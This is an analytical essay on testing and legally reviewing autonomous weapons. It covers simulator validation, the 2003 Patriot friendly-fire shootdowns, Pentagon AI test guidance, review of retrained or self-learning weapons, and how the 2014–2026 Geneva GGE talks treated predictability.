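With so many combinations to cover, testers depend on simulation, and someone has to establish that the simulator is accurate. Comparing its results with live trials checks it only in the conditions of those trials, and testers need it most for conditions they cannot stage. For example, a simulator that correctly predicts the results of daylight trials on a test range could still be wrong about how the weapon would behave in a burning village at night.

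Rare failures make it even harder to check a simulator against live trials. Suppose the simulator runs a million trials and gives a failure rate of 0.1%, while the munition's true rate is 3%. The million runs measure the simulator's rate precisely but add no information about the real munition. If the team then flies 60 live trials, there is a 16% chance that none will fail and the simulator will appear correct.

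Testers learn more from quantities they can measure on every flight, such as the distance at which the seeker first detects a vehicle or the confidence score it gives. If the simulator puts the average detection distance at two kilometres and the real average is 1.4, a dozen flights may be enough to reveal the difference. The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends comparing the spread of the results as well as the average. A simulator that gets the average right but makes every flight too similar will leave out the extreme cases that cause accidents.

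The guidebook calls the remaining difference between simulated and real behaviour the "reality gap". It recommends that the government own the simulators, so that the company that built the weapon does not also control the evidence. It also recommends that testers run the weapon's actual software in the simulators where practical, and the government may have to secure access to that software in the contract. The guidebook warns against relying too much on simulation, which it says should complement live testing rather than replace it.

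Reviewers need to take particular care with another recommendation, Bayesian statistics, which combines earlier knowledge with new results. A team might decide that its simulation is equivalent to 2,700 live trials without a failure, fly 300 real trials without a failure, and report an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. Nine-tenths of that evidence would rest on the team's trust in its simulator. This is acceptable if the team states the assumption in its report, because a sceptical reviewer can then remove it and return to a bound of 1%.

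### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American air defence system Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, after two decades of tests and exercises. The Army introduced Patriot in the early 1980s to defend against aircraft. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon spent $3 billion on improving the system's ability to destroy ballistic missiles, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). By 2003 Patriot was largely automatic. Software classified the objects the radar detected and recommended which to engage, while the crew supervised.

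Patriot did its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, found that the batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. But the system misclassified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Three crew members died in these two incidents. In a third, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. The US Army reported no deaths or injuries.

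This record looks much worse per engagement than per sortie or per observation. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements by American units, or 18%. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so roughly one in 20,000 ended in a shootdown. The Defense Science Board estimates that the 60 or so Patriot units deployed could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which makes the rate per observation tiny. At one shootdown per 20,000 sorties, a test programme with 3,000 friendly flights would have had about an 86% chance of ending without one, so counting shootdowns in tests would probably not have revealed the danger.

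Testers and crews had nevertheless seen the causes. The aircraft carried Mode IV, a system that identifies an aircraft as friendly by answering a coded radio signal. It performed very poorly in Iraq, and the Defense Science Board notes that many training exercises had already shown the problem. The Board's task force was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had also shown Patriot's software misclassifying the objects it tracked. The developers did not fully correct this, and the information did not reach the crews' training or procedures. These failures were common enough to appear in ordinary tests, even though the accidents they could cause together were rare.

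The Army assumed that the crews would catch the software's mistakes, but according to Hawley, no test ever checked this. The Army had trained the crews to react quickly and trust the system, and in the Tornado case they had less than ten seconds to decide. When earlier tests revealed problems with human performance, officials often set them aside as training issues to fix later, and mostly did not fix them. The most useful lesson for a weapons reviewer is probably that if a weapon's safety depends on a person correcting it, trials should also test how well the person does this, under realistic time limits and with errors the crew does not expect.

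The conditions had also changed. The Defense Science Board considered automatic operation suitable for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were over 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile. The Board found that Patriot was poorly connected to other air defence systems, which left a battery "very much alone". It recommended fixing Mode IV, connecting the systems better, and giving operators more oversight and control. It also suggested safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would have protected crews without any software improvement. The Board was cautious about causes because the surviving data were often insufficient to establish exactly what had gone wrong in each incident.

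The Army then tested new Patriot software meant to correct many of these problems. Hawley, whose team took part, reports that shootdowns of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" during the test. The crews had completed their training without reaching the required performance, so it was hard to judge how much the new software had helped. The Army's evaluators concluded that the system now required more of operators than the Army's training standard provided. Even so, these findings were mostly ignored in the request to release the software.

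Friendly fire is not strictly a concern of IHL, as Backstrom and Henderson point out, so a legal reviewer could have approved Patriot without considering these accidents. That would have been unwise, because software that misclassifies a friendly jet as a missile may also misclassify an airliner. Hawley notes that there was a warning in 1988, when the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Specialists in human error discussed that case widely, but Hawley found no mention of it in the Patriot programme's human-factors documents.

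### Official guidance on testing military AI

In 2015 Boulanin wrote that no one had yet found a reliable way to test the most complex autonomous systems. The Pentagon's developmental test office describes the necessary methods and tools as "still emerging" on its web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*. It has nevertheless published detailed advice, including a 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems and a companion volume on AI, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). The guidebook on autonomous systems does not claim that its methods are sufficient. It says that when a weapon acts without continuous human control, much of the responsibility for safety moves from the user to the people who designed and tested it.

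The rules for later tests, in which troops try out a system before it enters service, are stricter. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) separates the data for an AI model into four sets:

- training data, from which the model learns;
- validation data, which developers use to adjust it;
- test data, which developers and testers share;
- independent test data, which testers withhold from the developers.

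The independent set must not contain any example from the other three sets, and it must include both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of example. This partly solves the problem of the twenty retrained versions, because developers cannot adjust a model to examples they have never seen. It works less well if testers keep reusing the same set, since developers learn something about its contents from each pass or failure. The manual allows for enlarging the set over time, which would help.

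The manual also lists ways to judge whether the tests are adequate. Testers can measure how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely the test data match the environment where forces will use the system. Testers must explore failures caused by false or manipulated inputs, and survivability tests must include attacks on the AI, such as corrupting its training data or deceiving its sensors.

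One of the manual's requirements comes very close to testing for predictability. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret what the system does across its operating conditions, including when it leaves them. The manual does not prescribe a scoring method, but testers of the loitering munition could show a crew 60 scenes and ask before each run whether the munition will attack. If the crew is right 59 times but fails to predict an attack on a tractor, its overall score will be high even though it got the most important prediction wrong. Testers should therefore report wrong predictions by type, just as they should report missed tanks separately from attacks on tractors.

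The manual also sets no pass mark. Each programme defines the performance it requires, and the testers measure the system against that. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because the test procedures for it are the most mature. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until their test procedures mature. It therefore covers a seeker that learned to recognise tanks from labelled photographs, but not a drone that learned its search tactics by trial and error in a simulator. This leaves some of the systems that are hardest to predict without guidance.

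For systems that do fall within it, testing continues after fielding. Testers must support monitoring that detects when the data a system receives start to differ from its training data, as well as ways to disengage the system or return it to an earlier version. Continued testing makes sense because forces may soon collect more observations in use than testers could collect beforehand. But a record without failures from the first month of a war covers only the places and tactics of that month.

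### What lawyers need from the tests

Backstrom and Henderson argue that lawyers, engineers and the people who will operate a weapon need to work together on its review. Developers should know the relevant law, and lawyers should understand how forces will use the weapon so that they can turn its technical limits into practical guidelines. Secrecy makes this particularly difficult because states often divide the details of a new weapon among separate groups of cleared staff, and the lawyer may not be in the group that sees the test results. A lawyer who receives only a summary such as "99.9% reliable" cannot know whether the figure applies to tanks or tractors, or which of the 50 combinations it covers.

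Lawyers and engineers can also make testing easier by limiting what the weapon may attack. Backstrom and Henderson describe an American design for an autonomous munition that could detect a T-72 tank, ignore it as a low priority and keep searching until it found a mobile missile launcher. They presume that such high-priority targets are clearly military and therefore easier to program software to recognise. A munition with one distinctive target needs fewer trials than one that may attack any military vehicle. Some cases would still be difficult even if the software recognised the object correctly, and they mention ambulances that an enemy misuses as command vehicles.

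For the loitering munition, the most useful document would be a table with a row for each combination of conditions, showing the number of trials, the number of failures of each kind and the resulting bound. The table would keep rows with no live trials. The reviewer would also need to know how many separate flights the trials came from, who chose the conditions, and which results came from a simulator. If the munition has flown 300 clean trials over open farmland in daylight and none over villages, the reviewer could approve it for those conditions, provided a bound of 1% per tractor is acceptable there, and exclude villages until someone has tested it there.

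## Approval of weapons that are updated or keep learning

Approval based on those 300 trials covers the software version used in them. If engineers later change the munition's software, or the army uses the munition somewhere new, the reviewer has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies.

### Four kinds of change

A software patch changes part of the program but not what the munition has learned about tanks. If engineers fix a fault in the radio link, the trials over farmland should still be good evidence about the seeker. They can check this by running stored images from the trials through the old and new software and comparing the outputs. This check can miss changes in timing, so a few test flights are still worthwhile. For example, the new radio software might take computing power from the seeker, which would then process fewer images per second.

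Retraining before redeployment affects the evidence much more. Engineers add new images and adjust the seeker's neural network, and the new version may then classify any scene differently, even one unrelated to the new images. The old trials therefore tested a different seeker. Testers can run the recordings through the new version, but these show only what the old version saw on its flight path, and the new version might have turned towards another vehicle.

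If a weapon keeps learning during use, testers can measure only how it behaves before that learning begins. Two drones from the same batch may behave differently after a week at the front. A loitering munition has little time to learn before it destroys itself, so the problem matters more for reusable drones, or for munitions that send their sensor data to a shared model.

If a military uses an unchanged weapon in a new way, the earlier test results are still correct but may not apply. Trials over farmland, for example, provide no evidence of how it will perform over villages. Conditions can also change without anyone deciding to use the weapon differently, such as when the harvest brings more tractors into the fields or the enemy adopts new camouflage.

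### Rules for approving changes

A state can freeze the software, so that forces may use only the version that passed review and any change needs a new one. The evidence then always matches the software in use, but corrections are slow. The Lieber Institute describes a scenario from a May 2025 symposium in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the other side's sensors stop recognising them. Forces may need to correct such a failure within hours, but the US Army sends its legal reviews through a central office. In this scenario freezing mainly reduces military effectiveness, since overlooking tanks does not endanger civilians. But if testers found that the sensors mistook snow-covered tractors for tanks, freezing would also delay a correction needed to protect civilians.

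A reviewer can instead approve a range of changes in advance. The approval might allow retraining on new images of the same tank, provided that the target list and search area stay the same and each version passes agreed tests. The Lieber Institute suggests a similar arrangement, with one overarching review of the base system and authority for the military theatre to review modifications. Approving a range of changes only works if the reviewer describes the range in terms that someone can test. For example, the approval could require "no more than one wrong selection in 10,000 images of tractors that the developers have not seen", whereas "better recognition of the same tank" is too vague.

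Another option is to repeat the review only after changes above a threshold. American rules already set different thresholds. A Pentagon-wide directive requires a legal review of all modified weapons, according to the Lieber Institute. Under Army policy, when soldiers modify a weapon already in service, the earlier legal opinion lapses only if the changes substantially alter the weapon's purpose or expected effects. The Lieber Institute wants the Army to define substantial changes more strictly and to consider when retraining a weapon on new enemy tactics requires a new review.

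Finally, a state can review the weapon continuously in the field. It certifies the weapon for a limited set of scenarios, monitors it in operation and reassesses it when its behaviour changes. This is the only one of these rules under which the state collects evidence about a weapon that is still learning. *Legal reviews of in situ learning in autonomous weapons* (*Ethics and Information Technology*, 2023) describes growing support for such reviews and discusses whether they are lawful.

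### Whether field reviews satisfy Article 36

The doubt arises because Article 36 requires a review at stages that normally come before a weapon is used in combat. If a drone learns a new behaviour on Monday and a reviewer examines it on Friday, the state may have used an unreviewed weapon for four days.

Read plainly, Article 36 would require reviewers to anticipate, before deployment, everything that could cause the weapon to learn, what it would learn, and whether the result would be lawful. According to the paper, this is probably infeasible for all but the most tightly constrained systems. The paper argues that later reviews can also count, because states that review weapons generally treat a weapon as new if a modification changes its behaviour in a legally significant way. That practice doesn't seem to require the modification to be made by a person, so a weapon that changes its own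 behaviour may need a new review.

The review still has to come before the behaviour it covers, so the article proposes that each review cover what the weapon does now and whatever it might reasonably learn to do before the next review. The series of reviews satisfies Article 36 if reviewers are sufficiently certain that the weapon will stay within that range. Otherwise, the state would have to restrict the learning, review more often or keep the weapon out of use.

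The article also distinguishes which kinds of learning need a new review. A system that shoots at moving targets might learn to aim slightly ahead of them. This is "optimisation", which needs no new review as long as it does not increase the risk of unlawful behaviour. A new review is required if the learning creates or increases a risk to civilians. For example, a weapon might destroy more targets if it learned to attack closer to civilians than the original review assumed, so its designers would have to prevent it from learning this.

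The legal argument is persuasive because it preserves the preventive purpose of Article 36. It also gives the reviewer a useful question: what is the worst thing this weapon could learn before the next review? Engineers can limit some behaviour from outside the learning software, for example with a fixed boundary on the map or a maximum number of strikes. They cannot do this for recognition. A rule against firing within 200 metres of a civilian works only if the weapon recognises civilians, and if it is still learning to do so, the rule fails whenever the learning goes wrong. Limiting how much the network's settings can change does not solve the problem, because a small change may be enough to alter how the network classifies a particular image.

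The distinction between optimisation and riskier learning has a similar weakness, because showing that the risk has not increased, and so that no review is necessary, takes much of the testing that a review would need. Even learning to aim ahead may add risk. If it leads the system to fire at faster vehicles from further away, its missed shots will land in places that the original review did not cover.

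Reviews also face practical obstacles, some of which the article acknowledges. Reviewers may not be able to reach the weapons during combat, and each weapon may have learned something different, so a force with 500 drones could need 500 reviews. Researchers are working on systems that report their own learning, so that users know when a review might be due. These reports would show that a drone had changed but could miss its errors, since a drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank will still report a successful attack. An enemy could also stage scenes to teach the drones something harmful.

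The article's conditions are therefore easiest to meet when the limits that protect civilians do not depend on what the weapon learns. For example, a drone could learn to fly better in strong wind within a fixed area that people have confirmed is empty of civilians. For target recognition, it is probably safer to collect images in the field and retrain the classifier centrally, because testers can then examine a fixed version before anyone uses it.

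### How the thresholds are worded

The GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) covers both learning during use and other modifications in its rolling text, the Chair's successive drafts of elements for a possible agreement. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), recommends reviewing any change with "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Under a separate clause, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".

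The draft does not define "mission parameters", but the preceding clause mentions the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements, which are probably the parameters meant. If so, a drone could not extend its own search area, but it could change which objects it recognises as tanks, because its permitted target would still be "tank". The clause on reviewing changes therefore matters more for a classifier. Turkey's delegate also read the clause on mission parameters narrowly, saying on 4 September 2026 that it did not rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a person had already authorised, according to the United Nations transcript.

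Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some observers at a January 2026 consultation were concerned about the word "significantly". A few also pointed out that developers continuously update AI systems, and wanted the text to require new training and technical support after modifications. This would help with predictability, because a crew that knows how one version behaves may misjudge the next, even if the new version makes fewer errors.

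By September the debate was about the word "substantial". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that on 2 September Mexico shared Belgium's concerns about the word, Mozambique preferred "material", and the United Kingdom said that materiality was a more familiar standard in legal review. The next morning, the Chair's new draft used "material" throughout. According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair explained that terms such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous, but did not define "material" either.

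The choice of adjective affects how often a state has to repeat its review. "Significant" and "substantial" suggest that the size of a change matters, while "material" suggests that what matters is its relevance to a decision. Suppose a reviewer has approved the munition on condition that it attacks no more than 1% of the tractors it examines. An update that raises the rate from 0.1% to 0.3% triples it, which someone might well call significant, but the munition still meets the condition. An update that raises the rate from 0.9% to 1.1% also adds 0.2 percentage points and is a much smaller proportional increase, but it is clearly material because the munition no longer meets the condition.

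"Significant" could also cause confusion because statisticians use it for a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. If the old version attacks 3 of 300 tractors and the new one attacks 9 of 300, the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If each version were tested on 3,000 tractors and the error rates stayed the same, the difference would be significant. An army that used the word in this sense could avoid reviews by running fewer trials.

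States also disagreed about what a change has to affect. On 3 September the United Kingdom objected that the draft called for a review of whether the modification complied with IHL. It wanted the review to examine how the modification affects the weapon's ability to comply. Brazil recalled an earlier American proposal and suggested referring to changes in the circumstances in which forces can lawfully use the weapon. Brazil's test is probably the best, because a reviewer's conditions describe exactly those circumstances.

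Ukraine and Spain had defended the clause as a safeguard, but the United States said it could not accept the clause, and Russia wanted to delete part of the same paragraph as redundant. The Chair put the paragraph aside for further work, according to the United Nations transcript. Even if states never agree on such a clause, each state that updates its weapons will need its own threshold.

### A classifier retrained every week

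Suppose the army retrains the munition's image classifier every week on images from the front. The last full review approved the munition for attacking one model of tank over open farmland in daylight, with the 1% limit for tractors. In the first week, engineers add more images of that tank. In the second, they teach the classifier to recognise tanks with tyres on them. In the third, they add military fuel lorries to the target list. In the fourth, they don't retrain the classifier, but the army starts using the munition over villages.

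| Change | Frozen software | Range approved in advance | Review after a material change | Retesting needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More images of the same tank | New review | No review if it passes the agreed tests | No review if error rates hold | Withheld images and a few flights |
| Tanks with tyres | New review | New review, unless the range includes new camouflage | New review | Trials with tractors and with civilian objects that have tyres on them |
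| Fuel lorries | New review | New review | New review | Trials with military and civilian lorries in every approved condition |
| Villages, same software | Not triggered | New review | Not triggered | Trials over villages |

Even the routine update needs some testing, because testers can't know whether the error rates have held without measuring them. Repeating all 300 flights every week would take 15,600 flights a year. Testers could instead run thousands of newly withheld images through each version overnight and add a few flights to check the complete munition.

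The update for tyres could create a new risk to civilian objects. Farmers use old tyres to weigh down the sheets over stored animal feed, so a classifier that has learned to associate tyres with tanks might attack a feed store. The original trials may not have included a feed store. To support the 1% limit again, the team would need about 300 new passes over tractors without an error, and as many over tyre-covered civilian objects if the same limit applied to them. If the army cannot wait for these passes, the reviewer could allow the update temporarily on condition that a person confirms every target, or restrict the army to the old version wherever there are farms.

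Adding fuel lorries changes the legal question as well as the error rate. A military fuel lorry may look the same as a civilian one, so more images may not help. The reviewer might have to refuse this update or limit it to places with no civilian traffic.

Two of the rules would not require a review before the munition is used in villages, because its software has not changed. The December draft has the same gap, since it calls for reviews of "further development" and "modifications". Only the conditions on the original approval would stop the army from using the munition there. The US directive covers this case better, because a large enough change in the operating environment can require new senior approval.

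Continuous field review would cover all four weeks, but it would detect errors only after the munition had made them, and might miss them even then because the munition destroys itself. If the munition attacks a tractor and the army records the tractor as a tank, the image could go into the next week's training data with the wrong label. The next version would be more likely to attack tractors. Someone therefore has to confirm what each image shows before engineers train on it, without relying on the munition's own classification.

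Small changes can also add up. Suppose the munition attacks 0.5% of tractors at the time of the review and each weekly update adds 0.1 percentage points. No single update may seem material, but after six weeks the rate is 1.1%, which is over the limit. Testers who compared each version only with the previous week's would miss the total increase. The December draft does not specify which earlier version to compare an update with. Utrecht University's delegation suggested in September that reviews of modified weapons should ensure "continued compliance", which would fit a comparison with the last version that passed a full review.

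## How the Geneva talks treated predictability, 2014 to 2026

In the last week of the GGE's talks, states rewrote several clauses, including those on modified weapons and predictability. The word "predictability" was absent from the December 2025 draft and was added by the June 2026 draft. According to Human Rights Watch, it does not appear in the report that the GGE adopted in September 2026.

### The guiding principles and the 2023 report

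The CCW's parties agreed in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and later set up the GGE to continue the work. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, none of which mentions predictability. The most relevant, Principle E, restates the duty to review new weapons. Sweden later pointed out that this principle uses the word "must", according to the United Nations transcript of 2 September 2026. States had therefore agreed that new weapons must be reviewed before use, but not on how predictable they must be.

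The GGE's 2019 report came a little closer. Under a passage that Russia read out during the 2026 talks, states must consider the risk of civilian casualties when they design, develop, test and deploy these weapons. They should also consider other risks where appropriate, including unintended engagements and loss of control. Considering the risk of an unintended engagement requires an estimate of how the weapon might behave. But a state could conclude that the risk is high, record this and field the weapon anyway.

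By 2026 delegations were using the group's 2023 report mainly as a source of wording that everyone had already accepted. Sweden took from it the word "must" for legal reviews. The United States cited it for the rule that forces must not use autonomous weapons "if they are" of a nature to cause superfluous injury. France took the qualifiers "adequately" and "sufficiently", which became important when states argued about how predictable a weapon has to be.

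Later in 2023 the CCW's parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The Chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, proposed the first rolling text at the group's second session in 2024.

### How the words left the draft and came back

Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists versions of the rolling text from November 2024 and May 2025, as well as several partial revisions. At least one version from before December 2025 must have contained the four disputed terms (predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability), because in September 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed that the Chair had "reinstated" them, and France welcomed their reintroduction.

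None of the four appears in the version of 18 December 2025 from the GGE on LAWS, which uses different words for foresight. It prohibits the use of weapons whose "effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited". It also recommends that states ensure effects can be "adequately anticipated and controlled by those responsible for their use", for example by limiting target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. A third clause recommends testing and training so that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects.

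Acheson reports that when the Chair discussed this version with observers on 28 January 2026, some objected that it did not mention predictability, reliability or traceability. The terms came back in the version of 5 June. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) lists no version of the rolling text between December and June, so the change followed the group's March session. According to the United Nations transcript of 31 August, the Chair then put the June text into a draft final report, which he circulated on 7 July. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) asked states to keep the draft's requirement that the functions of identifying, selecting and engaging targets be "adequately predictable and reliable".

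On 11 August the Chair suggested a further revision that removed "adequately", which he considered ambiguous, and extended predictability from the weapon's operation to its effects. Under this wording, states "should" ensure that autonomous weapons operate in a predictable and reliable manner, and that their functioning and effects are predictable, explainable and traceable. Norway reminded the other delegations that the whole paragraph was expressly non-binding.

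| Version | The four terms | Anticipating effects |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | None | Ban on use if effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" |
| 5 June 2026 | All four; functions "adequately" predictable and reliable | Ban kept |
| 11 August 2026 | All four, without "adequately"; effects must be predictable too | Ban kept |
| 3 September 2026 | All four, with added explanation | Ban apparently kept |
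| Adopted report | None | Use and "anticipated effects" can be understood |

In the August revision, the Chair removed a vague qualifier from the clause, leaving a standard that seemed absolute and was harder to accept. Turkey objected that absolute predictability "is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems" and that the new wording, read literally, required a guarantee nobody could give. Norway replied that a good-faith reading would not require certainty. Norway was probably right about how lawyers would read the clause, but France, Singapore, Israel and the United Kingdom all wanted a qualifier put back.

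Australia made the most useful suggestion, that a weapon be sufficiently predictable and explainable "to inform the human judgment" and to ensure that its functioning and effects comply with IHL. A reviewer can test whether a weapon is predictable and explainable enough for those purposes. A commander deciding whether to launch the loitering munition over farmland needs to know how often it attacks tractors in those conditions, but may not need to know which pixels led it to classify a vehicle as a tank.

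### Positions on the four terms

Delegations spent much of 2 September on the terms, which the Chair called "the abilities". The table shows what eight delegations wanted, according to the United Nations transcripts of the morning session and, for the United Kingdom, the afternoon session.

| Delegation | Predictable | Reliable | Explainable | Traceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
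| France | Keep, with "adequately" | Keep | Keep, with "adequately" | Keep, with "adequately" |
| United Kingdom | Keep, with "sufficiently" | Keep | Keep | Merge into "explainable" |
| India | Could accept if reworded | Could accept if reworded | Reservations | Reservations |
| Israel | Keep, with "sufficiently" | Keep | Delete | Delete |
| China | Delete | Keep | Delete | Delete |
| United States | Omit | Keep, as something tests assess | Omit | Omit |
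| Russia | Define first | No specific objection | Define first | Define first |

Brazil, Ireland, Austria, Belgium, Chile, Peru and the ICRC also wanted all four. The delegations that disliked the clause disagreed about which words were the problem. None of those in the table asked the group to drop reliability, but Human Rights Watch lists it among the terms missing from the adopted report. The deletion therefore went further than the objections states had made in public two days earlier.

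Pakistan gave the fullest defence of the clause, treating its four terms as practical conditions for duties already in the rest of the draft. Another paragraph required people to judge, from a weapon's anticipated effects, whether its use would comply with IHL. Pakistan argued that they can do this only if they can anticipate the weapon's behaviour (predictability), and that the judgment means little unless the weapon behaves that way consistently (reliability). Other paragraphs called for investigations and individual accountability, which Pakistan argued are impossible without traceability and explainability. Brazil added that predictability and reliability follow directly from the need, under IHL, to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects.

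Russia said that it did not understand exactly what the concepts meant or how states would apply them. The United Arab Emirates and India also said that the group had no agreed definition or common interpretation of some of them. The discussion supported this objection at least for "traceable". Pakistan wanted traceability so that states could establish who was accountable. The United Kingdom said that the technical term generally means reconstructing the data and logic behind an AI system's outputs, not tracing a weapon back to a decision-maker. India, which had reservations about the word, separately proposed "tracing and record keeping" to stop weapons from reaching terrorists. A state could do any one of these things without doing the others.

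The objection is weaker for "predictable", which the ICRC and UNIDIR had defined years earlier, although their definitions differ. Russia offered to work on definitions, either separately or within the clause, but the group had less than three days left. Ireland and Norway did not think a full definition was necessary at this stage, because the group was collecting elements for later negotiators, not writing the treaty. That seems reasonable, but a short list of terms with provisional meanings would have given those negotiators more to work with than a report without the terms.

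### Existing law or something more

The United States objected on different grounds, saying that there "should not be an abstract requirement to understand the weapon system" because IHL contains no such norm. It was willing to use some of the terms if the text explained how they related to distinction, proportionality and precautions. Under its proposed replacement, states would test a weapon's reliability so that people could understand its capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects and use it in compliance with the rules on attack. The proposal keeps much of the practical content of predictability but sets no expectation about the test result. A state could find that a weapon behaves erratically and still have followed the recommendation, provided that it used the weapon lawfully.

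China wanted "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" deleted on grounds of sovereignty. It argued that international rules should not interfere too far in domestic affairs or ignore differences between armed forces. This argument is stronger against a fixed testing procedure than against the goal of predictability, because the clause did not specify how a state should achieve it.

Ireland objected to cutting the text back to the minimum that IHL requires, and called IHL "a floor, not a ceiling". Ireland and the ICRC pointed to the CCW's amended protocol on mines, which repeats general rules of IHL and then adds specific ones, including technical requirements for mine design. The precedent shows that the CCW can go beyond existing law when states agree to. It is less helpful as a model for this clause, because the mines protocol limits how many mines may fail to destroy themselves, which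 engineers can count, while no draft of the rolling text attached a measurement to "predictable".

Turkey was concerned about how the text might affect states that had not joined the relevant treaties. According to the United Nations transcript, it said on 4 September that it could join consensus on the understanding that the elements do not "create new legal obligations" or expand existing ones. It also said that each "must" in the text applies to a state only to the extent of that state's own obligations.

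If Turkey is right, deleting the four terms cannot have removed an obligation either, and a state that had to be able to foresee its weapons' effects in August still had to in October. But the deletion could affect how lawyers interpret that duty, because a government might later argue that states considered a predictability requirement and rejected it. The public record gives this argument little support. Most of the objections on 2 September concerned unclear terms, missing qualifiers and the lack of a link to IHL, and no delegation in the table claimed that forces may use weapons whose effects nobody can foresee.

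### Testing and legal reviews

A legal reviewer depends at least as much on the testing clause. The December text recommended "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". In August the Chair dropped "realistic" while trying to make the clause less ambiguous. He said the group had adjusted the language over time to keep battlefields from becoming testing grounds. Russia then proposed "simulations in the operational environment", which could be read as allowing tests on the battlefield. Brazil warned against any wording that suggested tests during real operations.

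Ireland and Australia wanted the word "realistic" restored. Ireland argued that purely virtual simulations would not be enough to show how a weapon performs in changing situations. The United Kingdom asked for simulations only "when necessary", since a state might establish performance by other means. The ICRC suggested simulations that are, as far as feasible, representative of the expected operational environment. This wording is the most useful for a reviewer because it ties the tests to the conditions of use. Belgium, Mexico, Singapore and India said they could support it.

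States also argued about whether legal reviews "must" or "should" take place. The December text used "should", and the August text used "must", qualified by "as appropriate" and by each state's obligations under international law. The United States, China, Israel and Turkey wanted to weaken or remove the "must", while Norway refused because it regards legal reviews as an obligation. By 4 September Turkey was listing paragraph 37, on legal reviews, among those that used "must". By then the terms describing what a reviewer needs to know about an autonomous weapon had returned to the text, but they were about to be removed again.

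### The ban on effects that cannot be "anticipated and limited"

The December ban covers weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the situation where forces use them. Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I already prohibits attacks whose effects "cannot be limited" as the Protocol requires, so only the word "anticipated" is new.

The grammar leaves some doubt about what "anticipated" adds, as it does in the ICRC's 2021 proposal for a ban. On the natural reading, a weapon is unlawful to use unless its effects can be both anticipated and limited. On the other reading, it is unlawful only if its effects can be neither anticipated nor limited, which would make the ban narrower than the existing rule. Israel assumed the natural reading when it objected that "anticipated" created an additional requirement.

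Suppose an army wants to send the loitering munition into a square kilometre where both tanks and tractors are moving, and nobody has tested it on tractors. The munition has one small warhead and cannot leave the square, so its effects are limited in size and place, but nobody can say whether it is more likely to hit a tank or a tractor. The December wording clearly prohibits this use. Israel proposed deleting "anticipated" and keeping "limited". Under that version, a lawyer could argue that the use is lawful, although the other rules on attacks would still apply.

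Israel argued that IHL requires reasonable efforts to assess the expected harm to civilians, using the information reasonably available before the attack. It said the law does not separately require that a weapon's effects can be anticipated, and that such a rule would be unrealistic because unexpected things often happen in battle. Austria found these concerns hard to understand. It said the ban had long been in the text without challenge and fully reflected existing law.

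Both arguments have merit. The Protocol forbids an attack that "may be expected" to cause excessive civilian harm, and a commander who can form no expectation cannot apply that rule, so the ban adds little to existing law for a weapon like the untested munition. The word "cannot" in the ban also partly addresses Israel's worry about surprises, because a commander who makes a sound estimate that turns out to be wrong has still used a weapon whose effects could be anticipated. The difficult cases are weapons whose effects are only partly foreseeable. The December text used "adequately anticipated" in its recommendation on human control but no qualifier in the ban, so Israel had some reason to fear a strict reading. Adding "adequately" to the ban would have addressed much of that concern without removing "anticipated".

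The United States accepted the ideas of limiting and anticipating effects but called the paragraph unclear and duplicative, because another paragraph already required forces to use these weapons in accordance with IHL. The ban on making civilians the object of attack also repeats existing law, yet the United States asked only for changes to its wording. Duplication alone therefore does not explain why the paragraph on effects should be removed. The American and Israeli reasons are also hard to reconcile, because the paragraph cannot both repeat the law and add a new standard to it.

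### Whether the ban sets the same test as predictability

The ban covers much of what the ICRC calls predictability in the broad sense, which is knowing the outcome of activating a weapon. The phrase "in the circumstances of their use" ties the test to the place and time of an attack, as operational predictability requires. Seeker B, which fails only in fog, would pass the test on a clear day but might not in fog. The ban is stronger in law than the clause with the four terms, because it prohibits a use, while the clause only recommends a quality.

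However, the ban covers only the weapon's effects, whereas the August clause also covered its functioning. If the army flies the loitering munition over an area that it knows contains only enemy tanks, it can anticipate the effects well enough even if nobody understands how the seeker recognises a tank. The weapon would still fall short of the August clause, which called for its functioning to be explainable. Reliability is also separate from foreseeable effects, since a munition that often misses may still have effects that are easy to anticipate. And anticipating effects before an attack does not give investigators the records or explanations they need afterwards.

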